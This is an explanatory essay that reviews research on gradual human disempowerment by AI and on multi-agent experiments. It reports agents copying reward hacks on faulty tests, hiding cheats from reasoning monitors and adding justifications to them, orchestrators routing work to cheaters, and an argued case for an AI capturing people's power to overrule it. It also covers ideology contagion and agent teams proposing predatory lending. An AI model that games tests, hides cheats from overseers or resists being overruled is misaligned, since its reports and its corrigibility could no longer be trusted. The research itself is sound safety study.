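Suppose five companies pay equal shares of the profit taxes. Each supplies 24, or 16 per cent of revenue, and can threaten to move abroad. One company can therefore put more than three times as much revenue at risk as a quarter of the population can. The companies ask for faster permits, and the government automates its regulators to provide them. It also trims the education budget, since skilled workers no longer bring in much tax. After some years, fewer officials and voters can judge what the automated agencies are doing, which makes further delegation look more reasonable.

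Finally, voters elect a government that promises to restore human review. Two companies leave, revenue falls by 32 per cent and the allowance shrinks as a result. Voters feel the loss immediately, while the benefit of human review is distant and uncertain. Each further year of delegation makes human review harder to restore.

Different choices could prevent this outcome. The companies' threat works only if another country offers them better terms, so an agreement among a few large economies would remove most of the threat. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them draw only the returns. People would then have an income that no annual budget could cut. They would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership, but courts and constitutions make it harder to seize property than to cut an allowance. The example also assumes that elections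 still change governments, and as long as they do, citizens keep some power regardless of how much tax they pay.

### Would owners stay in charge?

Davidson's main objection is that people will own the machines. If labour earns nothing, all income will go to the human owners of capital, who could have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easy to copy, so competition would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. Davidson argues that the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among a few people, which is a serious danger but a different one from the disempowerment of everybody.

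In a reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit argues that ownership may not bring control. Ordinary investors may struggle to keep a fair share of a radically changing economy, and property rights hold only as far as the state will enforce them. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the King's name although the King has little say in how it is spent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud drew a similar comparison with aristocrats who saw a huge new source of wealth growing around them but mostly failed to share in it.

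The comparison with kings supports the critics at least as well as it supports the argument. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that English and French kings did not slip into ceremonial roles without noticing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later monarchs gave up power with those events in mind. Monarchs can keep their titles after losing their power, but much of the transfer involved open conflict, which looks more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual one.

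People without wages are more vulnerable to losing what they own. A worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, but a pensioner who does may have nothing to fall back on. Everyone who lived entirely on capital or state payments would be as exposed as the pensioner. This strengthens the case that most people would become vulnerable, but it does not explain how the largest owners would also lose their power.

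### Would honest advisers help?

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the leaders of the most powerful governments and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could lose control if AI systems are aligned. They would have truthful, highly capable assistants to warn them, strong personal reasons to listen, and few enough rivals to make a deal possible. Ordinary people could also have such assistants to represent their political interests.

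Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the same exchange, Kulveit says that the thesis applies even to AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, but not to AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. An AI serving a ministry might be loyal to the ministry as an institution, and the minister could end up merely approving the AI's decisions. If it were loyal to the minister personally, it would help create a dictatorship. Davidson asks why ministers would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit answers that people nominally in charge of large institutions often already serve those institutions more than they direct them.

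*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that AI advisers help ordinary people, but argues that giving everyone an equally good adviser could still leave individuals relatively weaker, because corporations and states coordinate better than scattered individuals do. It concludes that people would also need a state designed to protect their power.

Advice also becomes riskier as people stop checking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only talk. Its influence grows as its answers lead the user to stop second-guessing it. So even if a test at launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do. For example, suppose a user starts by checking half of all answers, catches every error in the answers they check, and checks a fifth less often each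 month. At first, half the errors get through. After ten months, the user checks about 5 per cent of answers and about 95 per cent of errors get through, although the adviser is no worse than before. One embarrassing mistake could make the user check more often again, so the outcome depends on how often mistakes are discovered.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it "more convincing than I expected". In that version, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. Davidson still guessed that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 an additional 50 per cent chance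 that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction. The two estimates are for different outcomes under different assumptions, and neither is based on measurements.

### Would people notice and correct the problem?

A slow process leaves time to respond. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses corrective feedback loops, in which failures in weaker systems prompt researchers, companies and governments to act before stronger ones arrive. Carlsmith sees these loops as a reason for hope, though not a guarantee. Davidson adds that people will understand gradual disempowerment far better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it.

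Shulman made the related argument, in the comments on Christiano's post, that people with fairly well-aligned AI can use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage. If they can no longer undo that damage, they will go on to lose nearly everything. Institutions would therefore not drift for decades in a halfway state between these outcomes. This is a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because their thesis is most distinctive in its account of that halfway state. The best answer is that alignment might keep getting harder as AI takes on more complicated work, so that researchers never quite catch up.

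Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also makes this complaint, from a sociological perspective, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People form movements, resist technologies they dislike and elect governments to restrain them. The expectation of advanced AI may provoke a social upheaval before the technology arrives. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether states, markets and culture could check one another and give reasons why this might fail. But they say little about strikes, protest movements or backlash beyond predicting that these will lose their force. Jedlička shows that a forecast without opposition is incomplete, but not that opposition would succeed.

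Correction can also fail for reasons other than apathy. Christiano noted that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one and so be unprepared for a large one. Delegation also changes who would have to agree to a reversal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined handing work to 100 billion AI workers. In that scenario, people would have few alternatives, and most of the actors in the world would be AI systems that did not want the change undone.

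Some accounts make this loss of influence sound more certain than the evidence allows. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a causal chain within government. Selective outrage makes deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. Their own abilities then decline, they can no longer contest the system's decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. Each of the five links is plausible, but if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would complete only about a third of the time. Retraining staff or keeping one department independent might be enough to break it.

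### What it means to lose control

Davidson questions whether delegation is a loss at all, because people are often selfish and mistaken, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get themselves. Answering this requires a definition of control based on more than the number of decisions people make.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person who hires a builder has not lost control of their house if they can choose the design, see the result and have mistakes put right. Chin and colleagues list four requirements:

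- the ability to set goals and change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

In the tax example, citizens can still set goals by voting, but they can't sense what is happening when nobody understands the automated agencies, and their capacity to intervene shrinks when companies can threaten to leave. A bigger allowance would not fix either problem. Under this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, people would lose control of feeding themselves if automated markets disrupted the food supply in a way that nobody intended. Control is also relative to a particular group and a particular goal, so saying "humanity loses control" can hide that some people are still firmly in charge.

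*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's present influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and separately considers the probability that they lose it permanently. A country under emergency rule may score low today but still have a good chance of recovery. A prosperous country may score well even though it has dismissed everyone able to run its power grid, which puts it in greater danger of permanent loss. Most of the evidence researchers can collect concerns present influence, but the claim of existential catastrophe depends on the probability of permanent loss.

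Two further arguments concern whether aligning each AI system, or reducing competition, would be enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment, like corrigibility in the off-switch game, does not automatically carry over from single systems to a group. Someone has to establish it separately for the group and for the society in which the group operates. AI may also change the values by which people judge it. If years of using AI make people more willing to let it decide, a system could come to match their wishes without having changed. Großmann concedes that the experiments cited for the claim about groups never showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they do not prove that perfectly aligned agents would fail as a group.

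*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues formally that, even without competition, an AI constrained to protect people's welfare may find it rational to capture the process by which they overrule it. If people remain healthy and content, their loss of that power barely matters to an AI that values only their welfare. If this is right, agreements to slow down competition would be insufficient, and designers would have to make the AI value people's right to overrule it separately from their welfare. Like the off-switch game, the result assumes an agent that weighs gains and losses consistently.

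### How much of the argument has been observed

People have watched the early steps happen, while the later ones are mostly inferences from incentives.

| Step | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Historical, from taxation, conscription and rentier states; other causes are hard to rule out | States that come to depend on AI profits remain as responsive to citizens as before |
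| AI can replace people in the work institutions need | Observed for some tasks, such as drafting contracts and recommending products; inferred for nearly all work | Displaced workers keep finding well-paid work that AI does not take over |
| Competition punishes those who keep people in charge | Inferred from incentives | Firms that keep human review hold their market share for many years |
| Drift in one system weakens the others | Observed in cases such as tobacco lobbying; inferred for AI on a large scale | Courts, voters or public opinion regularly reverse harmful delegation |
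| The loss becomes permanent | Not observed | Institutions take decisions back from AI, and the cost of doing so does not rise with time |

Proponents and critics of the thesis disagree about whether people will still be able to get a decision changed when they object to it. Researchers could measure this in a single company or government office by recording how often people overrule an AI system and how much time and other resources this takes. If overruling the system took no more time or resources as people delegated more decisions, the claim that they permanently lose influence would be much harder to defend. Economic growth wouldn't be evidence for either view, because both sides expect prosperity in the early stages. The same is true of a fall in the number of decisions people make, since Davidson would expect that even in a future that went well.

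## Experiments in which agents copy rule-breaking from one another

It is much easier to test whether AI agents pick up misconduct from one another than whether a society can lose control over decades. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another in programming. Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions for each before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Hu and colleagues trained small models to cheat and then had them work with larger ones.

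### Where the first cheat comes from

Vaid used a set called ImpossibleBench for the problems with a faulty test, which a correct program always fails. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents they could instead write ABORT and explain what was wrong. Each agent could run the tests before submitting. A program flagged suspected cheats, and then language models read every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest, without being shown the experimental condition.

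When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their members' earlier submissions. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated (133 of 408), but the file was still empty, so copying cannot explain the higher rate. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence. Team members who saw an empty file without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence only describes how an automated check works, and cheating was banned throughout.

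In the study by Hu and colleagues, cheating first arose in training. Four small open models were trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment and then rewarded for passing a grader with known flaws. All four learned to pass without solving the problem, although the instructions during this training never mentioned cheating. In a separate version, where the instructions described and prohibited the cheats, cheating still appeared, but later and somewhat less often. In their written reasoning, two of the models hid or disguised about 30 per cent of their cheats, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. A supervisor who read the reasoning but not the code would have missed these cheats.

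In nearly all the other experiments described below, the researchers supplied the first act of cheating or the first misbehaving agent, so the results provide little evidence of how often misconduct begins in ordinary use.

### From one cheat to many

As Vaid's teams worked, their shared files filled with real submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This difference could partly reflect the problems themselves, since some may tempt every agent to cheat. Vaid therefore also wrote the shared file in advance and varied the number of accepted cheats in it. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two more raised the rates only to 100, 94 and 68 per cent. Most of the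 increase thus came from a single example, whereas agents in De Marzo and colleagues' conformity experiments tended to follow a majority.

The faulty test makes these rates hard to apply to ordinary jobs. Since a correct program cannot pass, almost everything marked as accepted in the file is a cheat, and an agent has almost no honest way to get its work accepted. The propagation factor depends on how much honest passing work dilutes the cheats, and Vaid's tasks allow almost no such work.

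Hu and colleagues used competition problems that agents could solve honestly, but many agents copied another agent's cheats. The table shows the results when the cheating agent was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, much smaller than most of the models it influenced. In the first column, an agent read five of the Qwen model's passing submissions for other tasks. In the second, the two agents worked side by side and could consult a shared memory of past submissions and results. In the third, the Qwen model wrote a plan in plain language and the other agent turned it into code, with both revising after each failure.

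| Model exposed to the cheating agent | Code: submissions that cheat | Shared memory: submissions that cheat | Plans: problems with any cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
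| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

These cheats came from the source agent's training. When Hu and colleagues used source agents trained with only the documents or only the rewards, at most about 2 per cent of submissions contained cheats. Plans from an untrained planner also led to almost no cheating.

A model that rarely copies cheating under one condition may copy it more often under another. After reading the Qwen model's code, Llama 3.3 70B never cheated on its first attempt and rarely did so when revising failed solutions, but it cheated on 41 per cent of problems when given a plan that pointed to the method. It may not have recognised the method in the code, or may have been unable to reproduce it without guidance. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheating on its first attempt. When Hu and colleagues let it revise failed solutions after seeing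 the test output, it cheated on about 15 per cent of the tasks it had failed at first if it had seen three of the Qwen model's submissions, and about 25 per cent if it had seen ten. A safety test limited to first attempts would miss this later cheating.

### Permission or a ready method

An agent may copy an accepted cheat because the cheat suggests that the team tolerates cheating, or because it shows a working method for passing. Vaid separated these two causes by changing parts of the shared file one at a time.

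The label on the code strongly affected how often agents copied a cheat. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Across the label experiments, the odds of copying were about 22 times higher when the file marked a cheat as accepted than when it marked the cheat as rejected, marked the acceptance as reversed or had no label (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44). Because the code itself was identical, this is strong evidence that permission affects copying.

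But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the file marked as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to get past a test that no correct program can pass. Combining results from three of Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes:

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
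| Nothing about what counts as accepted | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 cheated (64%) |
| Told that passing code is accepted | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) | 81 of 84 cheated (96%) |

In the bottom right cell, the cheat was also labeled as accepted. An example alone raised cheating more than permission alone, and the two together raised it most. The example multiplied the odds of cheating by about 30 in each row, and permission multiplied them by 13 to 15 in each column, so each seems to add to the other's effect. The exact multiples are uncertain because the comparisons are between different experiments and only three agents in the bottom right cell stayed honest.

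Agents also copy some examples of cheating more often than others. In one comparison, they copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. They also copied a cheat somewhat more often when the file attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than when it attributed the same code to their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

When agents explained why they had copied a cheat, they often mentioned that it had been accepted. Vaid gives these explanations less weight than the label experiments, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour. Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the pattern that appears when a prompt explicitly permits cheating. On a scale where 1 represents explicit permission, the pattern reached 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat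 and 0.35 when it saw an unlabelled one. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this difference adds little evidence.

The distinction affects what a supervisor should do after finding a cheat. Changing its label to "rejected" withdraws permission to use the method, but other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

### Spread through a network and along a chain

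To study how cheating spreads beyond a small team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each contained one planted agent that always cheated, 64 planted agents that submitted honest code and 191 live agents. Every agent saw the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In the networks where the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

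Copying did not explain all of the cheating. At most six live agents in each network, about 3 per cent, were next to the planted cheater, so most of the first 11 per cent probably started cheating for some other reason. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbour did and ran another experiment to find out why. Group size was not the cause, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the shared file was empty. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. The networks contained many honest agents who were failing the test, which could have prompted cheating in places the planted cheat had not yet reached.

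A planted cheat did not spread on a second programming problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid counts an agent once per round, so this figure corresponds to four of the 12 networks. Each agent worked on only one problem, so the result does not test whether agents that have learned to cheat will stop. Because no agent broke the rule on the second problem, the rise from 11 to 30 per cent comes from a single programming problem.

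In Hu and colleagues' chains of coding agents, the trained cheater gave examples only to the first agent and then left. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as the chain went on. On tasks the models found hard, cheating persisted in several chains. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model started the chain on these hard tasks and copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro continued it, cheating jumped between the second and third agents and stayed high.

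The cheats also changed along the Gemini chains. The first ones were bare, but later agents placed them inside normal-looking code and added comments defending them. A language model judged that these defences became more common and more persuasive. When Hu and colleagues gave other models five examples from the sixth Gemini agent instead of the original Gemma model, the rate of cheating rose from 12 to 67 per cent for Qwen3 235B and from 14 to 51 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The likely reason is selection. The propagation factor for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks was above 1 only when the examples contained a justification, so cheats with a justification would be copied more often than cheats without one. If so, a cheat can become more contagious as it passes between agents, without any agent intending this.

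### Does the habit outlast its cause?

The evidence for entrenchment is weaker than the evidence for contagion. Vaid gave agents two problems in a row. Some agents saw an accepted cheat with the first problem and the others saw an empty file, while all of them saw an empty file with the second. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Cheating therefore carried over to new work, but the agents could still draw on the earlier cheat in the conversation, so the experiment did not fully remove the original cause.

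Another experiment came closer to removing it. A fresh agent took over the second problem and received only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39 per cent after a cheat and 32 per cent after an empty file. Most of the habit disappeared without the conversation, as one would expect, because a model with fixed weights can keep a habit between jobs only if some text carries it over.

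Cheating lasted longer in Hu and colleagues' chains because the agents kept giving one another examples. It met the definition of entrenchment because it continued after its original source was gone, but the source's method was still in the code that each agent passed on. Hu and colleagues did not clear the shared code partway through a chain to see whether cheating returned. In both studies, cheating persisted mainly where earlier cheats stayed on record, so an organisation would need to inspect its shared files as well as its models.

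### Coordinators that favour the agent that cheats

An agent that never cheats can also spread cheating by giving more work to agents that do. Large teams often have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns each task to one of several others. Hu and colleagues let an orchestrator choose among one cheating coder and three clean ones. The orchestrator saw the coders' earlier submissions, how often these had passed, and what each coder cost to run. As a control, they replaced the cheater with a version of the same model that had not learned to cheat. Several orchestrators gave more work to the cheater than to the control, and the preference also appeared when the orchestrators had no information about size or cost.

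These effects could form a reinforcing loop. The cheating agent passes more often, so it receives more tasks. If the team shares that agent's submissions, other agents see more of its cheats, and some copy them. The policing model has a similar loop, because it uses past records to choose where to send the next patrol. However, Hu and colleagues measured the routing and the copying in separate experiments and did not test the whole loop. Nobody yet knows how fast it would grow, or whether an honest coder with a good record would stop it.

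They also tested a team in which four coders solved the same task and a fifth agent combined their work into one final solution. The final solution sometimes contained the cheat, most often when the fifth agent was Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and no honest solution passed. When at least one honest solution also passed, the cheat almost never reached the final solution. Honest success strongly limited cheating in the chains too. Teams are therefore most vulnerable to cheating on tasks that their honest members cannot solve.

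### Spread of attitudes, biases and ideas

Short, automatically graded programming tasks are only one kind of work, and reward hacking is a narrow kind of misalignment. Three other studies examined whether agents pick up broader tendencies from one another.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. In each of five rounds, the players exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers gave one player neutral instructions and measured 12 of its traits with yes-or-no questions before and after the game. In some games, its opponents had the same neutral instructions. In others, one opponent valued cooperation and the other was told to win by any means, including lying. The study covered more than 3,500 games and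 four models.

Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, rose the most, by 36 percentage points in the mixed games, which included a malicious opponent. In the neutral games it rose by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 25 points in the mixed games and 14 in the neutral ones, so competition could shift its answers even without a malicious opponent. But gpt-oss-120b barely changed on this trait, and Qwen2.5 72B became less Machiavellian in both settings, so two of the four models showed no general drift towards antisocial attitudes. The questionnaires also measured what the agents said about themselves with the game still in their context, not how they behaved in a later job.

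In Vaid's and Hu and colleagues' experiments, the misconduct was visible in the code. A supervisor would find it harder to spot a tendency that spreads through messages that seem unrelated to it. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied this with Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that happens to link certain numbers with certain animals. They told the first of six agents to favour one of these numbers and to share its enthusiasm with the second agent, which then talked to the third, and so on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the linked animal. Afterwards, they asked each agent for its favourite animal.

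The bias reached the end of the chain but weakened along the way. When the numbers were linked to lions, the first agent named a lion about 20 times as often as after a conversation about a random number, and the sixth did so about twice as often. The increases were much larger relative to a model that had held no conversation, but the random-number conversation is a better baseline because talk about random numbers also changed the answers. At the sixth agent, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

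Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful, and tracked their effect through a chain of three agents. On a test of common misconceptions, the average gap in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. An openly misaligned instruction had a much larger effect on the same model, lowering its accuracy from 78.7 to 63.4 per cent. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in the earlier title with "subliminal biases", which fits these small effects better.

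In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to make whole ideologies spread between agents. They used another language model to write and repeatedly improve messages meant to persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. In one setting, an agent carrying such a belief joined five others on a coding project. A belief in the supremacy of AI over people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, and some of these agents abandoned their work for it. It did not spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Both kinds of belief spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

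In the second setting, agents met in a chain of pairs. After each meeting, every agent lost its conversation and kept only its files. Messages could survive for many steps, though often in a changed form. One message about American technological dominance became a remark about the type of computer system the agents ran on. Agents tended to reword a belief into something they found more acceptable, and this acted as a balancing loop that counteracted harmful content.

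Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked for a specific, sometimes harmful, action. Agents passed the message on in 55 per cent of meetings when they stored it in a file that loads automatically into their instructions, but in only 17 per cent when they stored it in any other file. The rate was lower mostly because agents failed to mention the message. For the message to keep spreading, each carrier would have to meet about two other agents in the first case and about six in the second.

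Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited at present. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission. Agents with a job to do were also less likely to pass a message on, often because the job distracted them. The researchers used the same method to develop messages for a simulated social network, but none spread well by text alone. Agents there were more suspicious, and other posts competed for their attention. The researchers also searched Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful.

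Reward hacking looks harder to contain than the spread of an ideology. Vaid's instructions already prohibited the cheat, and a warning from a teammate largely failed once the cheat had been accepted in the shared file. An ideology usually has to draw an agent away from its assigned task, while a cheat gives the agent a way to finish that task and pass. Training an agent to concentrate on its task might therefore protect it against ideologies but not against cheats.

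### Why the same companies' models look different

Vaid's results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues on which models are at risk. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly copied at first.

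Part of the explanation is that the two studies tested different model versions. Hu and colleagues tested two Claude Opus models under identical conditions, and with five examples the rate fell from 74 per cent for version 4.7 to 16 per cent for version 5. Anthropic may have reduced the problem further by version 5.5, but Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, so the only evidence for this trend is two results from Hu and colleagues and one from Vaid.

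The instructions also differed. Vaid prohibited the cheat and told agents what to do if they could not complete the task. Hu and colleagues gave their agents no such rule and introduced the examples as solutions that had already passed the team's grader. An agent that copied an example was not disobeying an explicit order, and may have taken the cheat for a normal part of the team's code. This could help explain why a model such as Claude Opus 4.7 copied so much, though nobody has tested that model with the rule in place.

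A low rate of copying can also reflect a lack of skill. Hu and colleagues point out that some models may fail to recognise a cheat or to reproduce it. This explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test and reported it every time. It is less clear whether it applies to GPT-5.5, whose cheating increased after it saw its own solutions fail.

The two studies measured copying in entirely different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the models and how much from the set-up. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on Hu and colleagues' tasks, with and without a rule against cheating, would help separate these effects. Until then, a company choosing a model for a team of agents would learn more from testing it in that team, with its real instructions and shared files, than from either study's ranking.

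## Experiments on group decisions, collusion and conflict among agents

A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, even if no agent copies another's cheating. Each agent may see too little of the job to notice an ethical problem, or the agents may be so alike that they all make the same mistake. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Teams that earn more and behave worse

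*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. In 10 of the 12 tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so that profit and ethics conflicted. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the plan. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing the plan.

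Seven language models from different providers graded the plans on business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, while teams scored higher on business value. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received near-perfect ethics scores. Without the refusals, the ethics gap was still 2.27 points.

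The gap was especially wide when a bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to exploit poor borrowers and suggested helping them manage their money. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, keeping them in debt through repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

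Language models may give higher scores to cautiously worded plans, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 plans by what would happen if a company carried them out. People also rated the teams' plans lower, at an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' plans. The gap was somewhat larger in the models' ratings of the same plans, which averaged 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each plan.

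The other two tasks needed no judge, because the researchers could run the finished software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams' programs attracted more views and cut costs further, but they recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis. The ethics gaps were about 0.14 and 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the business plans.

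### Does dividing the work divide responsibility?

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that responsibility gets lost when a team divides its work. Manager agents split the task into narrow parts and often left out the ethical limits. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents doing financial projections or web searches did not. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, perhaps because each assumed that ethics was another agent's job.

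According to the team's documentation in one run of the news task, its program would limit misinformation, but the code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False articles made up 88 per cent of the program's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent's program. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither noticed the contradiction. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to put profit first. The harm to readers would be the same either way, but an ordinary software test might have prevented it.

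A team is also less likely to refuse than a single agent. When some agents would not take part, the others carried on without them. Suppose each agent has a 60 per cent chance of refusing a harmful request, and a team goes ahead if at least one member is willing. If five agents decide independently, all five refuse only about 8 per cent of the time, even though no agent is more willing to do harm than it would be alone. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so the real effect should be smaller. In the experiments, refusals accounted for about 22 per cent of the ethics gap.

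The evidence that teams of agents score lower on ethics than single agents is much stronger than the evidence for why they do. Shen and colleagues did not report a direct test of their explanation, in which every agent would receive the full request and its ethical limits. They did vary the structure of 90 consultancy teams with 3 to 16 agents, and found that ethics scores depended mainly on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics, and much less on the team's size, roles or email links. If narrow roles caused the harm, teams with more specialists should have behaved noticeably worse. Any division of the work may be enough to lower scores, since software teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with 0.95 for a single agent.

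Shen and colleagues chose all 12 tasks because profit and ethics conflicted in them. The results therefore show that a team can behave worse than a single agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### When copies make the same choice

Agents running the same model can fail together without any division of labour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a new branch (a separate line of work on the shared code). In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues followed a majority they could see, but copies of one model can agree without seeing one another's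 choices because they start out alike.

Such similarity does harm when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent making requests this often might have caused little trouble, so a test of one agent could have missed the problem.

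Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful mistake on a given day. They make one mistake a day on average, whether or not they are alike. If their mistakes are independent, people see a mistake on most days and can learn from it. If the agents always act alike, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 100 fail together.

Checking is also less effective when agents are similar. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

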